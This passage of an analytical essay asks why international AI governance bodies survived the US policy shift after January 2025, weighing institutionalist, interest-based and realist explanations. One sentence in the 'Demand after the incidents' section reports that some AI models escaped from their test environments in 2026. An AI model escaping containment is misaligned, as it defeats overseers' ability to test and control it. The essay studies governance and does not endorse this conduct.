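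The Hiroshima process has these protections only through the OECD. If each G7 presidency had been responsible for collecting the reports, the work might easily have lapsed in 2025, when Canada held the presidency and its priority was AI adoption. The network of AI institutes has no host like the OECD, and its joint testing has stalled.

These arrangements keep an organisation's meetings, publications and salaries going, but, as the tax deal shows, they cannot make a powerful member apply a standard that it dislikes.

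### Is either one a zombie?

| Measure | Hiroshima process | OECD work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | continues, mostly through the OECD | continues under the GPAI name |
| Membership | all G7 governments and a wider group of supporters, but several leading developers stay away | all OECD members, including the United States, and some other countries |
| Resources | no staff or budget of its own | permanent staff, a shared budget and voluntary contributions |
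| Mandate | same eleven actions, with more emphasis on adoption | broad, and last revised in 2024 |
| Output | 25 company reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026 | data, policy studies, incident tracking and tools for small firms |
| Influence | no clear case of a developer changing course | some effect on legal definitions, little on frontier developers |

The OECD's AI programme remains a working institution. It has kept its members and its broad purpose, and it publishes a great deal. It was as open in 2024 as it is now to the criticism that its publications lead to little change.

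The Hiroshima process is harder to judge because the verdict depends on how its mandate is read. It is making progress in getting organisations to explain how they manage AI risks. But after three years it has achieved little towards the aim in the code's title, which is to guide the conduct of those who develop advanced AI. Four or five leading developers describe what they do, nobody checks the descriptions, and others do not take part. Leaders ignored the process in June 2026, when they had an urgent disagreement about frontier models.

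The G7 process has also avoided some of the drift that historical institutionalists would expect. Governments have kept the eleven actions of 2023, but the OECD has added questions about AI agents, which were rare when the G7 wrote the code. OECD staff could add these questions without governments having to renegotiate the code. The process is therefore more than a zombie institution, although it has become a project of officials more than of leaders.

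The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. American officials will then decide how much attention the process gets, and could leave it off the agenda without cancelling anything. The OECD would still collect the reports. But all the growth in 2026 came from the host country's own organisations, and the Trump administration has not shown a similar interest in recruiting American companies.

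## Does the cost of building an institution explain its survival?

If the cost of building an institution protects it, the AI institutions that cost the most to build should have changed the least after January 2025. Nobody has published what any of them cost to build, so a ranking has to use their age, the time governments spent negotiating them, their legal basis, and their staff and funding.

The OECD's work on AI clearly took the most resources to build. It is backed by a 1960 treaty and a permanent staff, and its AI Principles were more than five years old when Trump returned to office. The UK institute ranks second, almost entirely because of its budget, which is about eight times that of the US institute. It was only fourteen months old when Trump returned, and ministers had created it without a treaty or a statute. The US institute was the same age and had an executive order, about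 $10 million a year and testing agreements with two developers.

The other three took much less to build. G7 governments negotiated the Hiroshima principles and code in about five months of 2023. A summit needs a host, a venue and a text that enough governments will sign. The network first met six months after it was announced and had no treaty, staff or budget. The differences among these three are small, and someone else might reasonably order them differently.

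All six institutions were still operating in December 2026, so the table compares them on the other five measures. Its last column ranks them by how much their work had changed since January 2025.

| Institution | Building cost (1 = highest) | Membership | Resources | Mandate | Output | Influence | Change (1 = least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD work on AI | 1 | same | permanent staff, shared budget | same | steady | modest, as before | 1 |
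| UK institute | 2 | same developers | up | narrower | up | developers report flaws it found | 3 |
| US institute | 3 | more developers | flat | partly converted | many tests, few published | little | 4 |
| Hiroshima process | 4 | same governments | none of its own | same code | more company reports | no clear case | 2 |
| Summit series | 5 | more countries | one summit at a time | almost entirely new | weaker promises | mostly from Seoul | 6 |
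| The network | 6 | same ten, without American leadership | none of its own | from safety to measurement | guidance instead of joint tests | no clear case | 5 |

The rankings by cost and by amount of change agree fairly well. The institution that cost the most to build changed least, and the two that cost the least changed most. If cost and change were unrelated, the rankings would agree at least this closely about one time in twenty (in 37 of the 720 possible orderings).

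That result is weak evidence because it depends on one case and a few judgements. Without the OECD, the chance rises to about one in six. Someone who thought the UK institute had changed less than the Hiroshima process, which is a defensible view, would swap two adjacent cases in the ranking and get one in sixty. The cases also aren't independent, since the OECD runs the reporting for the Hiroshima process and the national institutes make up the network.

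The reasons for this order also support the theory less than the order itself does. British ministers gave their institute more money because AI incidents had alarmed them, and a government that cares about a subject will spend heavily at the start and keep paying later. Cost and survival can therefore go together without one causing the other. The summits' agenda had begun to change before Trump won the election, so their place at the bottom is weak evidence about the effect of the policy shift.

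The Hiroshima process fits the cost explanation worst, because it cost little to build and its text hardly changed. Part of the reason is the OECD's staff. The other part is probably that seven governments would have to agree on any amendment, which makes the code hard to change regardless of what it cost to write.

### Too cheap to test the theory

The main objection is that Keohane's claim barely applies to these bodies. Five of the six were less than two years old when Trump returned to office, most were informal, and none of the five had needed a treaty. Governments built them in a few months and could rebuild them as quickly. If so, something else must explain their survival, and ranking them by how hard they were to build only shows small differences among bodies that were all easy to build.

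Institutionalists' own work supports the objection. Dijkstra and Debre expect mainly major organisations to last in this way, and in their data only one of the 49 organisations with 300 or more staff had ended. The OECD belongs in that group, but the network, the summits and the Hiroshima process have no staff.

The US institute costs about $10 million a year to run. Suppose that setting it up cost two years' budget, or $20 million. At 10% interest, that adds $2 million a year, so a government would found the institute only for a yearly benefit above $12 million but would keep it for one above $10 million. The setup cost would therefore explain the institute's survival only if its yearly benefit fell in the narrow range between roughly $10 million and $12 million.

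A much larger office would have a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a successor to CAISI with its own high-security computing. The center would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. At the lower figures, a government would keep the center if its yearly benefit exceeded $67 million, and would create it if the benefit exceeded about $83 million. Running costs matter most to the decision, and the government would save them by closing the center.

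By 2026 the Trump administration probably valued the US institute more than enough to found it if it had not already existed. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, reports that the 2027 budget request would raise the institute's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%. If the cost of replacing the institute ever protected it, it did so in the first five months of 2025, before Lutnick gave it a new role.

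The informal bodies cost very little to run, so almost any benefit is enough to keep them going, whatever they cost to build.

### Costs that no budget shows

Defenders of the theory can reply that an institute's budget leaves out most of what a government would lose by closing it. Expertise is the clearest example, because a government that dismissed its model testers would struggle to hire them back. According to FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers. AFPI's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from a think tank close to Trump, puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000 and describes hiring as slow.

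LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) draws on interviews with people in government, industry and universities. It describes the government's AI teams, including CAISI's, as small and overextended, with most of the country's AI security experts working elsewhere. Staffing is harder still for classified testing, because a background check can take many months. LawAI recommends a reserve corps of experts who already hold clearances, presumably because the government could not clear new people quickly in a crisis.

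A developer that hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed has to trust the testers to keep it secret and to understand what they find. That trust develops as the two sides work together, and money alone does not speed it up much. Even people who wanted a far larger centre planned to start from CAISI. In the version of the memo published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the first steps include building on CAISI's voluntary agreements and borrowing classified computing from the Energy Department's laboratories.

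This reply is partly right, and it widens the range in which the theory could work. If expertise, clearances and trust had cost another $50 million, an illustrative figure, the threshold for founding the US institute would rise from $12 million a year to $17 million, while the threshold for keeping it would stay at $10 million. But the total building cost would have to reach $200 million for a government to need three times as much benefit to found the office as to keep it. That is about what FAS expects a new high-security centre to cost, and it seems too high for a small, fourteen-month-old office.

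Legislators didn't know how much the office should cost either. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the bill to write the office into law, called his own figure of $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts.

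Some of the hidden assets also look easier to replace than the reply suggests. CAISI signed agreements with three more developers in May 2026, weeks after the White House removed its director. The companies may have signed because the office already had a record, but they also had a reason to please the government. Outside firms can supply some of the expertise too. In October 2026 Scale, an AI company, published DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the office.

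The reply also assumes that the administration cared about losing such assets, and its record elsewhere casts doubt on this. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, is older and far larger than the US institute, and Congress created it by statute. Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025) reports that it had lost about 1,000 of its 3,732 employees by June 2025, many through buyouts the government offered. Their skills were also scarce and expensive to replace. The agency stayed open, but if hidden costs had guided the administration, it would have tried harder to keep these people.

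Dijkstra and Debre distinguish general assets, which governments can put to new uses, from assets that serve only one purpose, which governments may write off. The ability to test a model for dangerous knowledge of chemistry is a general asset, because it is as useful for assessing a Chinese rival as for protecting the public. Hidden costs may therefore have helped to keep the American testers employed, although there is no direct evidence of this from 2025. These costs cannot explain why the summits survived, which have no testers and no classified work.

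### The organisations the United States left

The same administration left organisations that had taken decades to build. Ahmad (2025) reports in *US to Officially Withdraw from WHO in 2026 After Trump's Decision* that, within days of Trump's return, the UN received his formal letter of withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), for an exit in January 2026. The United States is also leaving UNESCO at the end of December 2026, for the third time according to NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations*.

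On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies. The list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), runs from the UN climate convention to the International Cotton Advisory Committee. Some entries are parts of the UN that have no membership to give up, so for UN bodies "withdrawal" means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) points out that the practical effect is hard to measure because the administration was already disengaging from some of the bodies listed.

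The exits continued that autumn. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reports that in September the United States gave notice that it was leaving GRECO, a European body that has monitored anti-corruption rules since 1999. Only Russia and Belarus had left it before.

None of the 66 bodies deals mainly with AI, but several work on digital policy. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries improve their cyber defences. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, devoted its 2025 technology report to AI, and the UN University studies AI governance. UNESCO, which Trump had already decided to leave, has a recommendation on the ethics of AI that all its member states adopted in 2021, when the United States was not a member. The OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that runs a yearly AI conference in Geneva, are not on the list.

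Of the bodies on the list, the Freedom Online Coalition is the closest match to the network of AI institutes. It is an informal group of governments that promotes human rights online and has issued statements on AI. It has no treaty, and the United States was a founding member. The administration was therefore willing to seek out and leave informal digital groups. Officials who found the coalition in their review could have found the AI network too, so the United States probably stayed in the network because officials saw some use in it.

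The United States left the WHO and UNESCO but stayed in the AI bodies, the opposite of what we would expect if the cost of building institutions kept governments in them. According to the American Society of International Law, Secretary of State Marco Rubio found the 66 bodies redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests. None of these reasons concerns how hard the bodies would be to rebuild. The Jerusalem Post quotes his complaint that such organisations "actively seek to constrain American sovereignty".

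Institutionalists can reasonably reply that the cost of building an institution is supposed to protect the institution itself, which can survive one member's departure. The departing government does not have to build a replacement, because the other members keep the original running and will usually readmit the government that left. GRECO's parent organisation, for example, said in September that it remained open to American cooperation. Replacement cost therefore gives the largest member of a shared institution little reason to stay. It should matter most for institutions owned by a single government, which among the AI institutions are the national offices.

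The organisations that the United States left have mostly kept operating so far. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after the United States had stopped taking part in the talks, and were still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogens and their benefits in October 2026. That month, IBTimes UK's *'They Are Going To Kill Us'* (2026) reports, the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed a separate UN declaration on pandemics. The WHO members' work on the agreement may be an example of the closer cooperation that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found after some exits. The American departure was still expensive. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, and the remaining members agreed to pay higher dues.

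Climate talks have also continued. Governments met in Antalya, Türkiye, for the annual UN conference in November 2026, ten months after the United States formally left the Paris Agreement. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), 18 members of the House of Representatives went there to press for renewed cooperation, and the United States is due to leave the separate climate convention in 2027. It is too early to judge UNESCO because the United States is still formally a member.

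The WHO took decades to build, and it kept working in its first year without one of its largest funders. This supports Keohane's argument better than anything in the AI record does. But about 190 other governments still want warnings of epidemics, and they might have paid for them regardless of what the WHO had cost to build.

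## Could government interests alone explain the outcome?

Governments may have kept the AI institutions simply because they found them useful, regardless of what it had taken to build them. A persistence effect would show only if a government kept an institution it would no longer have founded, or gave an existing institution a new task because starting another would have taken more effort.

The interest-based explanation can easily become circular, because anyone can infer a government's interests from what it did. A fair test has to use interests that governments stated, or backed with money, before the outcome.

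### What Washington still wanted

The US government's language about AI changed more under Trump than its needs did. Like Biden's officials, the Trump administration wanted tests for cyber and weapons risks and influence over standards, and it set out both aims in the Action Plan of July 2025. The plan came before the three new testing agreements, the network's change of name and the offer of American technology in Delhi, so one could reasonably use it to predict them.

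Government interests predict the outcome well. They also fit the near-absence of the Americans from the network's joint tests, which served none of the plan's aims. A persistence effect should also have preserved the working contacts with nine foreign institutes, since those were slow to build too, but the administration let many of them weaken.

Realists can explain why the United States stayed in the meetings. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *A New U.S. Grand Strategy*, the Harvard scholar Stephen Walt argues that if a country is absent when rules are written, some 190 others may follow a blueprint it would not have chosen. The Action Plan gave officials much the same reason to use their seats in international bodies. Walt does not consider Trump a real realist, partly because Trump picks fights with allies and cuts scientific research.

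The interest-based explanation is weakest for the first five months of 2025, when the administration kept paying for the US institute without having announced any use for it. Officials may have hesitated to dismiss people they could not easily hire back, which would be a persistence effect. They may instead have been waiting for the result of a review that Trump had ordered, which was due in July, and the wait cost only about $4 million at the institute's usual rate of spending. The public record of those months does not show which explanation is right.

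### Reasons in other capitals

Other governments had their own reasons to support the institutions. Britain, for example, worried about dangerous models, and Switzerland hoped for investment. Australia founded an AI safety institute after the policy shift.

In *How the International System Can Survive a Hostile Washington*, Ngaire Woods (2025), an Oxford scholar of global governance, applies this reasoning to the whole international order. Woods returns to Keohane's complaint that theories of hegemony deal only with the supply of order. Most countries are not dominant powers, and if they negotiate deal by deal, the strong will usually get their way. They therefore have reason to keep common institutions going without the United States. Woods adds that they must act quickly and together, or some may make separate deals with Washington.

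Her argument explains why the remaining members might want the AI network, but it doesn't depend on the network already existing. Nine governments that wanted safety in numbers could have founded one in 2025. Evidence of persistence would have to be a member that lost interest but stayed anyway, which would be hard to identify because membership requires so little.

The network's change of name in December 2025 is better evidence. The members that still used "safety" at home could have started a smaller network that kept the word, but they accepted a neutral name. Keohane's argument about amending old institutions would predict this, but so would a wish to keep the United States involved, which the members would also have had in a new network. The existing network probably made the compromise easier, although ten governments could very likely have agreed on a new mailing list and a meeting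 in San Diego without it.

### Demand after the incidents

Demand for oversight grew during 2026, as models improved quickly and some escaped from their test environments. By September, prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter regulation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Governments responded with money and new powers, including more funding for the UK institute and the June US order on access to models.

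This explains why some institutions grew in 2026 but not why they were still open when the year began. By the spring, they had survived more than a year of the new American policy. If government interests alone kept them open during that time, those interests must have been older ones, such as the Action Plan's concern about cyberattacks and weapons.

If existing institutions save effort, governments should have turned to them first when demand for oversight suddenly returned. Britain partly did so in October, when it promised its institute more money, but it also funded a new laboratory on AI and biological threats. The American government used its institute to test models but gave the classified cyber tests to other agencies. Most new activity between governments took place in new bodies.

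### A channel to Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports a White House statement that both sides would now use Trump's term "super intelligence". But the Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews.com also quotes, calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

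The Treasury led the work on the American side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the preparatory talks as part of consultations on the economy and trade. In *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, Mueller (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing", which Trump had visited in May. The September summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

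In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), ChinaTechNews.com's report of the speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen later in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

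None of the older AI institutions could have done this job, because China was not in the network or the G7, and a summit with 90 governments is unsuitable for confidential warnings. The decision to build something new is therefore weak evidence against a persistence effect. The choice of staff would be better evidence, because the American institute has spent two years learning how to test models before release. If its testers end up advising the Treasury, the old institution will have saved some effort. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left unclear who would run the channel and what would happen after an alert.

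The speed of the agreement matters more. Asia Times (2026) dates the first report of the planned talks to 21 July, and the leaders had a deal by late September. American and Chinese officials had met about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024 under Biden, but let the talks lapse. Once both wanted a new forum, the two rivals agreed on one within a few months. This suggests that informal bodies are easy to replace even when trust is low, although building a working channel will take longer than announcing one.

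Mearsheimer's argument about relative gains implied that cooperation with China would be the hardest. That cooperation has been very limited, but the two governments did agree on something, presumably because an accident with an AI model could hurt both.

### Pax Silica

The United States has put much more diplomatic effort into Pax Silica, a group it started in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The State Department runs the group, whose members hope to depend less on China. By June 2026 more than 20 countries supported it, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina joined that month, and Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), citing the Financial Times, also lists Greece and the European Union.

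At the June meeting in Washington, American officials presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which favours growth over restrictions. They also announced a system called Pax Pass to speed valuable AI products across borders, a training programme with Stanford University, and $50 million in foreign assistance, enough to fund the US institute for about five years.

In November the United States, India and eight other countries signed a further declaration in San Francisco, agreeing to share the task of protecting technology supply chains (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). The plans include a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how the governments will fund and monitor these commitments.

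Pax Silica borrowed little from the AI institutions. It deals with supply chains, which were never the network's subject, so the two hardly compete. But the declaration on AI opportunity addresses subjects that the OECD, the G7 and the summits had already addressed. American officials could have tried to amend one of those texts, but they would have needed the consent of governments that liked the existing wording. In a group of their own, they could write the first draft and invite those who agreed. For a powerful government, building a new institution can be easier than changing an old one with many members. Keohane's theory allows for this, but the option of building anew reduces the number of cases in which past investment protects an existing institution.

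The older institutions were still useful as meeting places. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 at the AI summit in Delhi, where ministers and executives had already gathered. Using an existing gathering saved governments a little effort.

### The United Nations

Washington opposed two new bodies, the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 without a vote. The panel's 40 experts are to summarise research on AI every year, and the Dialogue gives all governments a place to discuss AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Kratsios attacked the Dialogue in Delhi the same month, and it first met in Geneva in July.

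Governments already had the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the science on AI risks, and a series of large summits. Most still wanted UN versions, probably because a few rich countries had started the report and the summits, while every government has a seat in the General Assembly. Some expertise carried over, since Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, is also on the UN panel.

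The UN bodies relied much more on the UN itself. They used its procedures for choosing members, its officials, and the week in July when the International Telecommunication Union holds its yearly AI conference in Geneva. Using an existing institution saved governments a great deal of work and helped the majority go ahead over American objections. So the effect Keohane described shows up more clearly in old, general organisations such as the UN, which dates from 1945, than in the young AI ones.

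| Need | Older AI institution that might have served | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Test American models before release | US institute | used it, but gave classified cyber tests to other agencies |
| Test models in Britain | UK institute | expanded it, and funded a new biological laboratory |
| Warn a rival about an incident | none | set up a US-China channel |
| Secure chips and minerals | none, though the G7 and OECD could have hosted talks | set up Pax Silica |
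| Give every country scientific advice | International AI Safety Report | set up a UN panel with one prominent member in common |
| Let every country discuss AI rules | summit series | set up a UN Dialogue |

Governments used existing AI institutions for technical, national tasks, and mostly built new ones when they wanted to work with a different set of countries. Choosing members for a new group seems to be easier than changing the membership of an existing one. Expertise in testing is harder to copy, and of the factors in this record, it is the most likely to have helped institutions last for reasons other than government interests.

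The United States acted in a similar way after it refused to join the League of Nations in 1920. *League of Nations Redux?*, a Carnegie Endowment article (Patrick, 2025), describes how it organised its own diplomacy, including a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922 and a pact against war in 1928. The League continued to meet and settled some minor disputes, but it could do little when great powers clashed. The AI network has a less serious job, and the United States is still a member. Even so, the division of labour looks similar, because the network handles routine technical work while Washington arranges its own talks on the most sensitive questions.

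### Keohane and Nye, and their critics

Institutionalists have not treated the period since 2025 as a vindication. Keohane and Joseph Nye's *The End of the Long American Century* (2025) is mainly about American power. They argue that when two countries trade, the one that depends less on the other has the advantage. China sells about three times as much to the United States as it buys, so Trump has leverage. They think he is wasting it, because bullied partners will reduce their dependence when they can and coercion destroys "soft power", the ability to get one's way through attraction.

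Keohane and Nye also write that international order rests on a stable distribution of power, on norms and on institutions, and that Trump has shaken all three. Leaders who want cooperation on global problems will have to "construct and maintain" institutions. In 1982, Keohane stressed that institutions are much easier to maintain than to create. In the 2025 essay, he and Nye instead emphasize that somebody has to do the work of maintaining them, and that the American decline may not be temporary. They do not discuss AI, so they are not predicting that the AI institutions would survive.

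The point about dependence does apply to AI. When the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the other G7 leaders had no comparable technology to withhold in return, so they looked for an exemption.

Other scholars expect a mixture of outcomes. *The Future of Global Governance and World Order* (Leeds, Mosley and colleagues, 2025) introduces fifteen essays in the journal *International Organization* and lists four possible outcomes for an institution: it may prove resilient, keep its legal form while its practices change, adapt, or be replaced by an alternative. Together, the essays describe all four. Trade rules may hold up better than people fear, while governments have kept refugee law in place but found ways around it. In UN peacekeeping, staff who want the organisation to continue have accepted more modest goals.

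That last observation fits the AI institutions well. In the network, officials agreed on a technical agenda that no government would object to, and in the Hiroshima process the OECD's staff turned a code for frontier developers into a questionnaire that a transport operator could fill in. Such officials do help institutions survive, but the institutions may lose their original purpose in the process. One contributor, Weymouth, doubts that existing economic institutions can govern AI at all, and expects rival alliances between governments and large technology firms. Pax Silica and the executives' session at Evian both look like steps in that direction.

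John Ikenberry, the best-known defender of the liberal order, said in Asia Experts Forum's *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* that its collapse was now "more likely" because the administration was trying to dismantle the order rather than just stepping back from leading it. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, predicts a less dramatic outcome, with overlapping regional orders and weaker universal institutions.

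Realists reply that none of this is surprising. Walt says institutions matter as tools of powerful states but "can't stop powerful states from doing what they want". The historian Marc Trachtenberg goes further, arguing on The International Security Podcast (2026) that the historical evidence does not support liberal claims about how the rules-based order arose and what its key institutions did. If he is right about the postwar institutions, which had treaties and thousands of staff, it would be strange to expect more from the AI institutions.

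Walt's account fits American behaviour in AI very closely. It explains less well why most American allies supported the UN panel over Washington's objection, although a realist can answer that the panel has no power over anyone. Both sides would also have predicted that the United States would stay in the standards work. The AI record alone is therefore not enough to choose between them, and the interest-based explanation has the advantage of needing fewer assumptions.

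### If nobody had built anything before 2025

Suppose that in January 2025 there had been no AI institutes, network, summits or Hiroshima process, and no OECD programme on AI. NIST, the OECD, the G7 and the UN would have existed as they did, Trump would have taken office, and AI would have advanced at the same pace. The percentages below are rough judgements of what governments would have built by December 2026.

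| Institution | Chance that something similar would exist | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| American testing office | 85% | the government wanted tests for cyber and weapons risks |
| British testing office | 85% | ministers were alarmed by incidents in 2026 |
| Network of testing offices | 35% | pairs of countries can cooperate without one |
| AI summit series | 50% | hosts gain from it, but other large meetings exist |
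| G7 code with company reports | 15% | the White House disliked codes of conduct |
| OECD work on AI | 90% | member governments want advice on an important technology |

On these odds, interests alone would have produced between three and four of the six. The US-China channel and Pax Silica would almost certainly also exist, since the older bodies contributed so little to them. The UN panel and Dialogue might even be stronger without a rival report and summit.

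The testing offices would probably be younger and more secretive. An American office founded in 2025 or 2026 might well belong to the NSA or the Energy Department instead of NIST. It would have had little time to negotiate access with developers before the dispute with Anthropic in June. Britain, which shelved its AI bill in early 2025, might have waited for the incidents of 2026 before creating an institute. It would then still have been hiring testers when it needed results.

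Company safety frameworks would also be less common. Without the Seoul summit, European and Californian legislators might have had to base their rules on the practices of the three companies that already had safety frameworks.

The network and the G7 code are the institutions governments would be least likely to found today, so they are the best candidates for a persistence effect. However, there is no clear case of a developer changing its behavior because of either one.
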